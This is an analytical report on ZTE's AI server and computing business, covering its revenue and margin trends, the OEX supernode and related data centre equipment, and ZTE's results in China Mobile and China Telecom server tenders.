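# ZTE's AI servers and computing infrastructure business

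## How ZTE moved from telecoms networks to computing

ZTE is a partly state-owned Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, based in Shenzhen and founded by Hou Weigui in 1985. It makes base stations, optical transmission systems and routers for mobile and broadband networks, as well as phones and home devices. Its shares trade in Shenzhen and Hong Kong. In 2025 it had about 65,000 employees, almost half of them in research and development, and revenue of RMB 133.9 billion (roughly $20 billion), according to ZTE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its traditional customers are carriers, the companies that run telecoms networks. China's three largest are China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom.

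ZTE now earns more than a third of its revenue from computing equipment, which it defines as servers, storage, switches and data centre products such as power and cooling systems. However, ZTE's accounts divide sales by type of customer into three segments: carriers' network, government and corporate business (which includes internet companies), and consumer business. The same server counts towards the carriers' network segment if ZTE sells it to China Mobile, but towards government and corporate business if it sells it to a bank. The annual report's breakdown of revenue and margins therefore has no separate line for computing.

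### Terms

An AI server is a computer built around accelerators, which are chips that do the parallel arithmetic used in AI. Graphics processors (GPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs) are accelerators, and are counted as "cards" in Chinese tenders. Customers use AI servers for training, which sets a model's parameters from data, and for inference, which runs the trained model to answer requests. Large models need more accelerators than a single server holds, so operators have to link several servers. A supernode, called a "SuperPOD" in ZTE's English filings, connects many accelerators with very fast links so that they work like one large machine. Engineers call this scale-up. Scale-out means connecting many servers or supernodes over a data centre network.

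Software ties a buyer to a family of chips, because programmers write for Nvidia's accelerators on a platform called CUDA and for Huawei's on another called CANN. Customers can buy Huawei's accelerators, called Ascend, in machines made by Huawei or by partner server makers. Carriers buy much of this hardware through centralised procurement, a national tender that splits a bulk purchase into packages shared among several bidders. Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200, a Hopper-generation accelerator, only under a US export licence.

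### The strategy and the reasons for it

ZTE calls its strategy of selling computing equipment alongside telecoms networks "connectivity + computing". The phrase dates from at least autumn 2023, when ZTE's statement on the first nine months of that year, in Mobile World Live's *ZTE announces 9-month revenue of RMB 89.39 billion*, listed "connectivity + computing power" as the company's two directions. The chair, Fang Rong, still called the strategy new in the 2025 annual report, and the computing business became large enough to significantly change ZTE's accounts in 2025.

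ZTE moved into computing mainly out of necessity. With the main 5G build-out over, the three carriers cut their capital spending from about RMB 353 billion in 2023 to a planned RMB 260 billion in 2026 and spent more of it on computing, according to *从通信设备到AI算力，中兴通讯2026年前三季度实现营收1168亿元* (王, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Guang Yang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in Tomás's *ZTE boosts computing revenue as AI strategy gains traction* that ZTE had "no choice" but to develop the computing business if it wanted to keep growing. He also thought ZTE had an advantage over some Chinese rivals because it could still work with US chip suppliers.

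Xie Junshi, an executive vice president at ZTE, argues that AI resembles telecoms because both require engineers to make chips, hardware, software and scheduling work together in a very large system. "The more complex something is, the more it plays to ZTE's strengths," he says in Cheng's *ZTE redraws growth strategy beyond telecoms as AI demand builds*, a 36Kr Brand article best read as promotion. On this view, customers compare the total cost of owning a cluster over its life, so a supplier that can tune the network, power supply and cooling together has an edge even if its individual chips do not.

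ZTE's experience supports part of this argument. ZTE has designed chips since 1996, including switch chips and processors that move data between servers. Its *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) reports that the company's power equipment supplies more than 1.05 million 5G base stations and that the company has over 500 data centre projects. These are ZTE's own figures, but AI clusters do need this kind of work. The argument is weaker on cost. Accelerators and memory make up most of the price of an AI server, and ZTE buys both from other companies. ZTE earns a margin for combining them, but most of the server's value goes to those suppliers.

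### Growth in computing revenue

ZTE's revenue rose 10.4% in 2025 after falling the year before. Tomás reported that computing revenue grew by about 150% and made up 24.6% of the total. That is roughly RMB 33 billion, up from about RMB 13 billion in 2024, so revenue from ZTE's other businesses fell by about RMB 7 billion. Net profit fell by a third to RMB 5.6 billion.

The pattern continued in the first nine months of 2026, when revenue rose 16.2% to RMB 116.8 billion and net profit fell 23.7% to RMB 4.1 billion. Computing revenue grew by more than 70% and reached 38% of the total, according to ZTE's own summary in 中华网's *中兴通讯：“连接+算力”驱动增长* (2026). ZTE (2025) put the share at 25% a year earlier. Computing revenue therefore rose from about RMB 25 billion to RMB 44 billion, while all other revenue fell from about RMB 75 billion to RMB 72 billion.

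Growth within computing has also shifted towards data centre products. In the first nine months of 2025, servers and storage grew by 250% and data centre products by 120%, according to RCR Wireless' *ZTE reports revenue of $14.5 billion in Jan-Sep*. In the same months of 2026, servers and storage grew by a little over 70%, from a much larger base, and data centre products by almost 130%.

Computing made up about 43% of ZTE's revenue in the second and third quarters of 2026. Its share for the first nine months was lower, at 38%, because that period includes the weaker first quarter. ZTE (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of RMB 34.99 billion, of which 27%, or about RMB 9.4 billion, came from computing. Over nine months, computing brought in about RMB 44.4 billion of the RMB 116.84 billion total. Subtracting the first quarter leaves about RMB 35.0 billion from computing in the second and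 third quarters, out of total revenue of RMB 81.85 billion. The 43% share is calculated from rounded percentages, and ZTE has not published such a figure.

Computing's share of revenue was about 42% in the second quarter and 44% in the third, based on the half-year share of 35.1% in ZTE (2026). Computing revenue fell slightly between the two quarters, from about RMB 17.9 billion to RMB 17.0 billion, and its share rose only because other sales fell faster. Total revenue had also fallen from the second quarter to the third in 2025, so the drop may just be seasonal.

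### Why profit fell while sales rose

Gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, explains most of it. Ernst & Young Hua Ming audited the annual figures in the table, but the figures for the first half of 2026 are unaudited.

| Segment | Revenue 2025 (RMB billion) | Gross margin 2025 | Revenue first half 2026 (RMB billion) | Gross margin first half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
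| Carriers' network | 62.9 | 48.1% | 31.8 | 38.1% |
| Government and corporate | 37.2 | 11.0% | 27.6 | 15.8% |
| Consumer | 33.8 | 18.3% | 18.6 | 18.4% |
| Whole company | 133.9 | 30.3% | 78.0 | 25.5% |

ZTE's gross margin in 2025 was 48% on sales to carriers and 11% on sales to government and corporate customers. A server maker passes the price of chips and memory on to the customer and adds a small markup for design, assembly and service. ZTE's raw material costs rose by a quarter in 2025 to RMB 76.9 billion, which was 82% of its cost of sales.

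ZTE's government and corporate segment gained less gross profit in 2025 than its carriers' network segment lost. The growth rates in the annual report imply that government and corporate revenue rose by about RMB 18.7 billion, but gross profit by only RMB 1.2 billion. Carriers' network revenue fell by RMB 7.5 billion and gross profit by RMB 5.6 billion.

Internet companies reduce ZTE's margins further because they order servers in very large quantities and can choose among many suppliers, which gives them bargaining power. Yang called their contracts "a double-edged sword" because they raised ZTE's revenue in 2025 but "significantly" reduced its profit. ZTE's five largest customers across all its businesses accounted for 45% of its sales that year.

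In the first half of 2026 the margin squeeze moved to the carriers' segment, where revenue fell 9.4%, costs rose 19.2%, and the margin fell by almost 15 percentage points. ZTE attributes this mainly to a changed product mix. It reports that sales of wireless equipment to Chinese carriers fell while sales of computing equipment to them grew rapidly, which suggests that low-margin servers are displacing high-margin base stations in the segment ZTE used to rely on. The split between the carriers' segment and government and corporate business therefore doesn't separate ZTE's old business from its server business.

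### The third quarter of 2026

ZTE's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was RMB 1.31 billion, almost five times the RMB 264 million of a year earlier. More than half of it, RMB 715 million, came from non-recurring items, and RMB 691 million of that came from selling financial assets and from changes in their value, according to 东方财富网's *中兴通讯Q3净利大增，算力营收占比提升，毛利仍阶段性承压* (2026), a republished Southern Metropolis Daily article. The remaining RMB 592 million or so came from ZTE's ordinary business.

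Operations accounted for nearly four fifths of the increase in profit, a larger share than of the profit itself, though from a very low base. In the third quarter of 2025, ZTE lost RMB 225 million before non-recurring items, and non-recurring gains of about RMB 489 million turned that loss into a small profit. Between the two quarters, the result before non-recurring items improved by about RMB 817 million, and non-recurring gains rose by RMB 226 million.

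ZTE partly credits cost control for the quarter's results, but the figures give that little support. Research and development costs rose from about RMB 5.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to RMB 6.0 billion, calculated by subtracting the half-year totals from the nine-month ones. Gross profit rose by about RMB 2 billion because sales grew by RMB 9.8 billion, even though the gross margin fell 1.29 points from a year before to 24.56%, according to 金融界's *天风证券维持中兴通讯增持评级* (2026).

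### Internet companies, rank and overseas sales

In its annual report, ZTE claims to serve all the "leading" internet companies, but it does not name its internet customers. Yang, an informed outsider, says ZTE does business with Alibaba and ByteDance, and attributes its growth in 2025 to big contracts from such firms. The size and terms of these orders are not public. Tencent appears in ZTE's filings as the supplier of agent software for a ZTE cloud computer, but that does not show that it buys ZTE's servers. ZTE's largest customer in 2025 accounted for RMB 27.4 billion, a fifth of all sales. ZTE does not name this customer either, and it could just as well be a carrier as an internet company.

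Alibaba's plans give an idea of the demand. In February 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming, promised more than RMB 380 billion over three years for cloud and AI hardware, more than the company had spent on them in the previous ten years. In May 2026 Alibaba's executives said they would exceed the plan, as 王 reports. The original sum averages about RMB 127 billion a year, close to ZTE's revenue in 2025, so even a small part of it would be a large order for ZTE. But such a budget also has to cover chips, networks and facilities. Many other server makers compete for it, and ZTE's share is unknown.

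ZTE is plainly a large seller of servers, but its rank among those competitors is less clear than its filings suggest. It claims a "leading position" in China in general-purpose servers with x86 processors and in AI servers for what it calls the "CUDA-like" ecosystem. It cites no research firm, market share or ranking for this claim, although it cites a ranking by Omdia for its optical ports and a rating by the research firm GlobalData for its high-end routers. Its wins in carriers' tenders do not show how it stands with internet companies. Its computing revenue does not show its rank in servers either, because it includes sales of switches and whole data centres.

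Overseas sales are the other source of growth. They rose 12.4% in 2025 to RMB 44.2 billion, a third of total sales, and then 33.1% in the first half of 2026, while sales in China fell 0.9%. Much of this is ordinary telecoms business, as carriers in Asia, Africa and Latin America build 5G and fibre networks. Some of it is computing, as ZTE supplies Chinese internet companies and manufacturers that are expanding abroad, and has deployed data centre products on a large scale in Indonesia. The gross margin in the first half of 2026 was 26.9% abroad and 24.7% at home, whereas in 2025 the home market was more profitable.

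### The case for a low-margin business

The best evidence in ZTE's favour is the margin in its government and corporate business. It rose from 8.3% in the first half of 2025 to 15.8% a year later, while revenue grew by 43.5%. ZTE attributes the rise mainly to better margins on servers and storage. If ZTE were just cutting prices to gain market share, the margin would have fallen. ZTE does not explain whether the improvement came from better contracts, a richer mix of products or component prices, so it is hard to know how long it will last. Tianfeng Securities, a Chinese broker, kept its positive rating on the shares in November 2026 because it believed new sources of growth were replacing old ones.

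Gross profit from government and corporate customers has so far only partly replaced what ZTE has lost from carriers. In the first half of 2026 it rose by about RMB 2.8 billion, while gross profit from carriers fell by about RMB 6.5 billion. For the combined figure to rise over a full year, server margins would have to keep rising or network sales would have to stop falling. Yang advised that ZTE must balance growth and profitability in 2026. 王 asks whether a larger computing share can improve margins and cash flow as well as revenue. Fang Rong concedes much of this in the annual report, where she expects the commercial model for AI computing to "take time" and calls for a balance between scale and profit.

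The strain is most visible in ZTE's cash flow. Net cash from operations fell from RMB 17.4 billion in 2023 to RMB 3.9 billion in 2025, and was RMB 715 million in the first nine months of 2026. Servers tie up money because the maker has to buy expensive parts before it can deliver, and ZTE has been buying heavily. Its inventories rose from RMB 47.0 billion at the end of 2025 to RMB 54.6 billion in June 2026 and RMB 73.6 billion in September. If the orders arrive and component prices hold, ZTE will sell this stock at a margin it has already shown it can earn, but it has little gross margin to absorb the loss if customers delay or prices fall.

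## The OEX supernode and the equipment around it

Xie bases the case for ZTE as an AI supplier on complexity, and the supernode is the most complex computer the company sells. ZTE launched its current supernode, OEX, on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to 凤凰网科技's *中兴发布OEX超节点新品* (2026).

### Why large models need supernodes

A model's parameters have to sit in the accelerators' memory while it runs, and large models don't fit on one chip. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, calculate the minimum number of chips for Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 810 GB. An Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory, and the software needs to keep about a fifth of it free, so it takes eight chips to hold the model. By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need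 55. Operators can store parameters in fewer bytes, but they also need memory for the text that users are working on. Training takes far more chips. For Llama 3.1, Xu and colleagues estimate at least 64 for memory alone, and over 23,000 to finish in 60 days.

Engineers can split a model by layers, so that each group of chips computes its own layers and passes the result to the next group. This puts little load on the links. But they often have to split individual layers too, which is called tensor parallelism. For example, if a layer multiplies an input x by a matrix W, chip 1 can hold the top half of the matrix, W₁, and chip 2 the bottom half, W₂. Each chip receives the matching half of the input, so chip 1 computes x₁W₁ and chip 2 computes x₂W₂. The layer's output is the sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, so the chips have to exchange their partial results and add them before the next layer can start. They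 repeat this in every split layer. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, need a further exchange because those parts sit on different chips.

While the partial results travel, the chips may have nothing to do. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which communication takes 10–40% of the time in inference and 30–45% in training. Faster chips don't shorten this wait. If a step takes 100 milliseconds and the chips spend 40 of them waiting, doubling the chips' speed cuts the step to 70 milliseconds, and waiting takes up 57% of it. Engineers can hide some of the delay by giving the chips other work, but the rest depends on the links. According to *StrataCL*, the usual scale-out connection carries tens of gigabytes per second, compared with nearly 400 for the links inside Huawei's supernode.

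### A cabinet without cables

OEX stands for "Orthogonal Electrical eXchange". ZTE sets the compute trays, which hold accelerators, at right angles to the switch trays, which hold switch chips. Every compute tray crosses every switch tray, and a connector at each crossing plugs one directly into the other. The cabinet has no backplane (a large circuit board that trays plug into) and no internal high-speed cable, whereas many supernodes connect these trays with bundles of copper cable.

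Setting the boards at right angles lets every compute board meet every switch board. For example, if a cabinet had 16 horizontal compute boards with 8 GPUs each, and 8 vertical switch boards behind them, the boards would cross at 128 points. With one link from every GPU to every switch board, each crossing would carry 8 links, for a total of 1,024. A GPU on the top board could then reach a GPU on the bottom board through any one of the switch boards. If all the boards were horizontal, most compute boards would touch no switch board, and cables or a backplane would have to carry the 1,024 links. These numbers are illustrative. They fit ZTE's stated maximum of 128 GPUs per cabinet, but ZTE's descriptions of OEX give no board counts.

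智东西's *AI算力竞争进入系统时代！中兴OEX超节点发布，重新定义AI工厂底座* (2026), a promotional article, gives the most detail on the benefits. It says the signal path is at least 30% shorter than with cables and the design avoids about 6.5 decibels of loss. A loss that size lets only about 22% of the signal's power through, so avoiding it leaves room for faster links, which lose more in copper. Cables and their connectors are also a common cause of faults, and technicians can swap a failed tray in minutes, whereas repairs used to take hours. All of these are ZTE's claims.

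Alibaba Cloud describes the same right-angle arrangement in its Panjiu AL128 server, and also claims that it cuts replacement time from hours to minutes. 智东西's *燧原科技在WAIC展出高性能超节点，六大优势提升部署效率* (2026) reports that Enflame, a Chinese accelerator maker that built a supernode with ZTE on the OEX design, also sells a cabled version. Enflame presents the cabled machine as the mature option, with more flexible networking and a lower barrier to deployment. Cables give the designer some freedom about where to put things, because the trays don't have to line up exactly as they do when they plug straight into each other.

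ZTE also advertises fast delivery, promising in its interim report a complete system three to six months after requirements are agreed. Other sources use the same figure for different work. In 中金在线's *WAIC 2026开幕* (2026), Lightelligence, an optical chip company that worked with ZTE, says an accelerator maker's development work takes three to six months with OEX and 18 to 24 months without it. In 第一财经's *中国算力大会“年度重大突破成果”揭晓* (2026), the figure is the time needed to adapt a chip to the system. Delivering a cabinet with a chip that already works in OEX is a much smaller job than adapting a new chip, so a buyer would need to know which of these ZTE is promising.

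### Beyond one cabinet

For larger systems, ZTE and five partners developed Matrix, which connects OEX cabinets through optical circuit switches. These switches steer light along paths that software has set up in advance, whereas an ordinary network switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data, and turns the signals back into light. Skipping these steps saves power and time, and Lightelligence puts the delay at around 100 nanoseconds. Optical circuit switches cannot sort individual packets, but operators can rearrange the paths to suit each training job.

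It is unclear how far OEX can scale. ZTE said in its August 2026 interim report that OEX can expand to 16,000 cards, or 125 full cabinets. In October, its third-quarter statement described computing clusters of 100,000 cards, which would fill 782 cabinets. ZTE has not explained the difference, but the August figure is for the OEX product and the October one is for a "computing cluster", so the larger number most likely includes many supernodes joined by an ordinary scale-out network. Both figures are design limits and don't show how many chips can work together at full speed. Xu and colleagues define the effective size of a scale-up system as the number of accelerators over which it maintains the required bandwidth with a bounded delay. No such figure has been published for OEX, even for one cabinet.

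### Which accelerators run in OEX

Two companies have announced supernodes based on OEX. Enflame and ZTE launched the ESL64-O on 18 July 2026, according to IT之家's *燧原科技联合中兴通讯发布云燧ESL64-O超节点* (2026). It uses Enflame's own accelerators, with Chinese processors, switch chips, network chips and DPUs, which take over networking, storage and security work from the main processor. The name suggests it has 64 accelerators, half of ZTE's maximum for a cabinet. MetaX, another Chinese GPU maker, presented its S600 at the conference where the ESL64-O was launched. The S600 combines OEX with the optical switching used in Matrix, and MetaX's machines run its own software, MXMACA, according to 中华网's *沐曦股份与中兴通讯超节点联合方案荣获SAIL之星* (2026).

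The other two accelerator makers in the Matrix project, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX, are listed as partners, but the announcements don't mention any OEX machine with their chips. Only Enflame's and MetaX's accelerators are publicly tied to a specific OEX product, and the evidence for these is limited to launches and exhibits. MetaX claims that more than ten large clusters are in operation but doesn't link any of them to the S600.

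ZTE's interim report says the product won the conference's SAIL Award "for two years in a row", but ZTE may be counting a 2025 award that went to a different design. Lightelligence won that year for LightSphere X, an earlier supernode based on its optical links, and OEX came out a year later. In 2026 the Matrix project won a prize called SAIL Star. Lightelligence says LightSphere X has been deployed with several thousand cards, but it does not name the accelerators.

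Matrix was also among 15 winners at the China Computing Power Conference in September 2026, and OEX won a product prize at the Wuzhen internet expo in November, the second in a row for a ZTE supernode, according to 金融界's *乌镇之光| 中兴通讯AI工厂完整价值链亮相，OEX超节点等多项成果获奖* (2026). None of these award notices includes test results, and the launch reports and ZTE's filings contain no independent benchmark of OEX. Claims about its speed, power use and failure rate therefore rest on statements by ZTE and its partners.

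### The cost of an open design

ZTE designed OEX to accept CPUs, GPUs and DPUs from different makers. ZTE changes the make of GPU by replacing the accelerator baseboard and a few other modules, and keeps the rest of the cabinet. It has also opened its mechanical and electrical specifications so that other companies can build trays. 证券时报's *国产超节点集结WAIC 算力竞逐各显神通* quotes an industry insider who contrasts this "compatible" route, which the server maker H3C also follows, with Huawei's practice of developing everything itself. ZTE has a practical reason to choose this route because it has no data centre accelerator of its own to favour, as the list of in-house chips in its interim report includes none.

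Even the hardware is open only within limits. OEX supports several protocols for communication between chips, including RDMA, OISA and SUE. 智东西's incomplete list of these protocols does not include Nvidia's NVLink or Huawei's Unified Bus. Alibaba Cloud claims that its own right-angle server supports both.

Software is the larger burden, because a program that runs well on Enflame's chips needs new work before it runs well on MetaX's, and that work can matter as much as the hardware. Hu and colleagues, some of whom work at Huawei, rewrote the communication software for Huawei's CloudMatrix384 supernode, and inference throughput rose 1.9 times on the same chips. Their method uses Huawei's links, which let each chip directly address the memory of all the others. They also got part of it to work on Nvidia GPUs, so some of the effort carries over. Still, a customer with three makes of accelerator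 would have to do much of the tuning three times, or pay someone to do it.

ZTE's AI Booster software platform gives users one way to manage different accelerators. It assigns jobs to chips, recovers from faults and helps customers train, adapt and deploy models. ZTE reports that the platform works with more than 200 models and offers "seamless migration". A platform like this can let users run a model without knowing which chip it runs on, but each chip still needs an efficient version of the model.

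Using several makes of chip in a single job is even harder. If two chips share a layer, the faster one must wait for the slower one at every exchange, unless engineers divide the work unevenly. Lightelligence promises that combinations of chips in Matrix will perform better than the sum of their parts, but gives no measurements to support this. Xu and colleagues list connecting different kinds of device among the field's open problems. Enflame's machine has one make of accelerator, and for most customers the main benefit of OEX will probably be the choice of supplier rather than the ability to mix chips.

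### Comparison with CloudMatrix384

| | OEX | CloudMatrix384 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per cabinet | Up to 128 | 32 |
| Size of the supernode | One cabinet, or more with optical switches | 384 accelerators in 12 compute racks |
| Accelerators | Enflame and MetaX in announced products | Huawei's Ascend 910C |
| Links between chips | Several protocols | Huawei's Unified Bus |

Each CloudMatrix384 compute rack holds 32 chips, in four nodes of eight. A full OEX cabinet holds 128 accelerators, four times as many, so three cabinets would hold 384. The denser packing saves floor space, and the shorter distances make it easier to use copper for the links.

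But the number of cards does not measure computing power, because accelerators differ so much. Xu and colleagues list peak speeds of about 0.78 petaflops for the Ascend 910C and 2.25 for Nvidia's B200, in a number format common in training. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.) At peak speed, 32 B200s therefore match about 92 Ascend 910Cs. If the chips in an OEX cabinet were a quarter as fast as the 910C, all 128 together would only equal one CloudMatrix rack. The term "card" is also imprecise, since each 910C package contains two separate chips. Performance also depends on memory and on the share of peak speed that real programs reach.

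Hu and colleagues measured the links in Huawei's system. A chip could read another chip's memory in the same node at 170 gigabytes per second, with a delay of 0.7 microseconds. Between nodes, the delay tripled to 2.1 microseconds, but the speed fell only about 12%, to 150 gigabytes per second, which is a good result for a machine spread over 12 racks. There are no comparable figures for OEX. The 100 nanoseconds quoted for Matrix covers only its optical network, while Huawei's delays cover the whole path to another chip's memory.

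Huawei now has a newer supernode, the Atlas 950, which Xinhua's *Domestic AI supernode products draw attention at World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2026) pictures at the same show as OEX. According to 证券时报, the Atlas 950 takes 1,024 chips and has 256 terabytes of shared memory, and H3C's latest supernode also scales to 1,024 cards. ZTE's density advantage is therefore narrow, because although it can put many accelerators in one cabinet, its rivals already sell much larger supernodes.

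### Servers, chips and data centre equipment

Most AI work doesn't need a supernode, since smaller models fit in a single server, and ZTE sold GPU servers long before OEX. TweakTown's *ZTE's first 'flagship GPU server' for China has NVIDIA H800 AI GPUs* reported that ZTE's R6900 G5 paired Intel processors with Nvidia's H800, an accelerator designed for China under US export rules. ZTE has also offered GPU servers with Chinese x86 processors and with its own ZFX processor. Its range now includes general-purpose servers, storage, and all-in-one machines for companies that want to run a model on their own premises.

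ZTE uses its own chips around the accelerator, such as the ZFX and a DPU called Dinghai. Matrix cabinets use an in-house switch chip that handles 57.6 terabits per second. Lightelligence does not say who designed the chip, but it was probably ZTE, because ZTE's three largest switches handle 115.2, 230.4 and 460.8 terabits per second, exactly two, four and eight times the chip's capacity.

These switches form the scale-out network between servers. Ordinary Ethernet drops packets when a switch runs out of room for them, and the sender then resends them. In AI training, one late packet can hold up every chip that needs the result. A "lossless" network avoids dropping packets by signaling senders to slow down before the switch is full. ZTE claims that its version uses 98% of the network's capacity and responds to congestion within 5 microseconds. It also says customers run it in clusters of up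 to 10,000 cards.

Dense cabinets also need a different power supply. If each of 128 accelerators used one kilowatt, together they would draw 128 kilowatts. This takes a current of 2,560 amperes at 50 volts, close to the usual level inside a server rack, but only 160 amperes at 800 volts. The heat lost in a given conductor rises with the square of the current, so the higher voltage cuts that loss by a factor of 256 or lets the builder use much thinner copper. ZTE offers 800-volt direct current for this reason. It also offers liquid cooling to remove heat from the chips, and promises that cooling and other overheads will add less than 15% to the energy the computers use.

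ZTE builds 90% of such a data centre as modules in the factory, and quotes four and a half months to deliver a 20-megawatt site. This part of the AI business depends least on the choice of accelerator, because a building with enough power and cooling can house chips from Huawei, Enflame or Nvidia.

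## ZTE in the server tenders of China Mobile and China Telecom

China's state-owned carriers publish the results of their server tenders, often with the winners' names, shares and bids. The country's internet companies keep their server orders private, so the carriers' results are the best outside evidence of which kinds of server ZTE sells.

### The carriers' budgets

王 reports that the carriers' computing investment rose in the first half of 2026 by 71% at China Mobile, 97% at China Telecom and more than 80% at China Unicom, although their total budgets are shrinking.

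China Telecom plans to spend about RMB 73 billion in 2026 and to raise computing's share from 25% to 35%, according to an investment firm's note, 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记：258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026). Computing would therefore get about RMB 25.6 billion. In 2025 China Telecom planned to spend RMB 83.6 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *The three major telecom operators have launched a battle for computing power* (2025), and 25% of that is RMB 20.9 billion. If it kept to its 2025 plan, its computing budget is growing by about 22% over the full year, so much of the 97% rise in the first half is probably due to timing.

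China Mobile has the largest budget of the three. It planned RMB 37.3 billion of computing investment for 2025, and Caixin reported in November 2026 that the company would invest RMB 100 billion in 2027. China Mobile intends to build the country's largest AI computing network by 2028, using only Chinese chips and including a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, according to MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025). China Mobile did not name the chip makers.

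### Why a bid is not an award

Each package in a centralised procurement usually covers one type of machine, and the carrier can set a price ceiling. Server makers bid for a whole package. The carrier scores and ranks the bidders, and the ranking determines each winner's share.

China Mobile's July 2026 tender for its data centre in Hohhot shows how it divides orders among bidders. According to C114's *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡* (2026), the first-placed bidder in the larger of the two packages would supply 1,920 cards, or 71.43%, and the second-placed bidder 768. If only one bidder qualified, it would supply all the cards. China Mobile would reject any bid above the price ceiling.

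A bid is therefore a price for the whole package, and a winner receives only its share of that sum. For example, Digital China, a Chinese IT company, announced in November 2026 that its subsidiary Shenzhou Kuntai had bid RMB 11.67 billion before tax in another China Mobile tender. It won 2,048 of the 20,480 cards, or a tenth, which puts its share at about RMB 1.17 billion.

Winning a tender does not bring in revenue immediately. Carriers first publish a list of candidates, later confirm the winners, and then order the equipment in batches. China Telecom's latest supernode contract, for example, runs until the end of 2027, with deliveries to several sites as orders come in. Published figures are also hard to compare because some include 13% value-added tax and others do not.

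### China Mobile's inference servers, 2025

China Mobile divided its 2025–2026 tender for inference servers, worth more than RMB 5 billion, into packages by software. Packages 1 to 4, for machines in the CUDA ecosystem, were worth just over RMB 1.7 billion including tax. Packages 5 and 6, for machines that run Huawei's CANN, were worth about RMB 3.4 billion.

ZTE won in three of the four CUDA packages and took 70% of the largest, according to C114's *中国移动33亿PC服务器大单，中兴通讯夺头标！* (2026). Its awards totaled about RMB 885 million, or 51% of the CUDA packages by value and about 17% of the whole tender. H3C followed with RMB 548 million and Inspur with RMB 297 million.

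Different companies won the CANN packages. Wallstreetcn lists Henan Kunlun with about RMB 837 million, Huakun Zhenyu with RMB 668 million and Yangtze Computing with RMB 597 million. MLex identifies all three as Huawei partners that sell servers with Ascend chips. Their awards total RMB 2.1 billion of the 3.4 billion, so either other Ascend sellers won the rest or these rough estimates are too low. ZTE's award was the largest of the six, although the CUDA side of the tender was half the size of the CANN side.

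The term "CUDA" in this tender could cover chips from companies other than Nvidia. Reuters reported that Kunlunxin, a chip designer 59% owned by Baidu, had announced more than RMB 1 billion of chip orders for China Mobile's AI projects. Kunlunxin's accelerators are compatible with CUDA, so developers can move programs written for Nvidia's chips to them with less work than to Ascend chips. Kunlunxin would sell the accelerators to ZTE, H3C and other companies that supply China Mobile directly.

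The two sets of figures suggest that a server maker keeps little of the contract value. ZTE and H3C together won contracts worth about RMB 1.43 billion. If all of Kunlunxin's orders were for those contracts, its chips would account for at least 70% of the value, before counting memory, processors and other components. Kunlunxin did not say how its orders were divided among ZTE, H3C and any other buyers, or whether they covered other projects, so the share could be lower. But a share that large would be consistent with the thin margins in ZTE's accounts.

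### China Telecom's 40,000 servers

In June 2026 China Telecom named the candidate suppliers of 40,000 high-performance servers to cover its needs in 2026 and 2027. 快科技's *华为系大获全胜！中国电信4万台服务器采购完成* (2026) reports that all the equipment is Chinese. One package has 28,000 servers with Arm processors, and the other has 12,000 "C86" servers, whose Chinese-made processors run software written for the x86 chips of Intel and AMD.

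ZTE ranked first in China Telecom's C86 package with a bid of RMB 3.287 billion, ahead of H3C, Inspur and Lenovo, according to 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026). ZTE's share of the order is not public. That month, China Mobile gave ZTE 40% of a package in which it ranked first among the same four candidates. A 40% share of the China Telecom order would be worth about RMB 1.3 billion.

In the Arm package, Huakun Zhenyu ranked first with a bid of RMB 8.149 billion, and Yangtze Computing won 20%, or just over RMB 1.6 billion, as 证券时报's *超16亿元 烽火通信旗下长江计算中标中国电信高性能服务器集中采购项目* reports. The leading bids for the two packages total RMB 11.44 billion, just below the budget ceiling of RMB 11.55 billion. They average about RMB 291,000 per Arm server and RMB 274,000 per C86 server, so ZTE's package was worth less mainly because it had fewer servers.

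Liu (2026), in *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance*, presents the result as a victory for Huawei's ecosystem. Huawei did not bid, and the notices do not name any processor, but the winners' links to Huawei are strong circumstantial evidence. All six winners in the Arm package have public links to Kunpeng, Huawei's family of Arm server processors, according to The Next Web's *China Telecom’s $1.7bn server deal hands Huawei a big win* (2026).

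The Next Web also treats the purchase as AI infrastructure because AI agents need ordinary processors for scheduling and moving data. But these servers are general-purpose machines that a carrier can use just as well for billing or cloud storage. The tender shows ZTE's strength in x86-type servers but provides little evidence of its position in accelerators.

### China Mobile's general-purpose servers

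China Mobile's tender for general-purpose servers for 2026 and 2027 was larger still, with about 62,900 machines in 11 packages. The awards came to about RMB 17.7 billion, or RMB 281,000 per server, by the rough count in C114's *177亿元！中国移动2026-2027年PC服务器集采落地，谁是最大赢家？* (2026). Huakun Zhenyu won the most, RMB 2.276 billion, and ZTE came second with RMB 2.016 billion, or 11% of the total. Inspur, Yangtze Computing, H3C and Henan Kunlun each won between RMB 1.77 billion and RMB 1.92 billion, and nine smaller winners shared the rest.

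Arm machines made up 40,896 of the servers, or 65%, a record for a single purchase by a Chinese carrier. ZTE's best result was in a package of 10,809 x86 servers, where it ranked first. Its 40% share was worth about RMB 1.3 billion, almost two thirds of everything it won in the tender. C114's *中国移动PC服务器集采再开两包，开标金额43.5亿元* (2026) gives the awards for that package and one other. ZTE's total for the two is no higher than its share of the x86 package alone, so it apparently won nothing in the other.

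The rest of ZTE's awards probably came from x86 machines too. That package cost about RMB 300,000 per server, and at this price the tender's roughly 22,000 non-Arm servers would cost RMB 6.6 billion. ZTE, Inspur, H3C and Lenovo together won RMB 6.62 billion, which suggests that they took nearly all of the x86 servers and that ZTE supplied about 30% of them. This estimate assumes similar prices across packages, but a few Arm servers in ZTE's total would not change it much.

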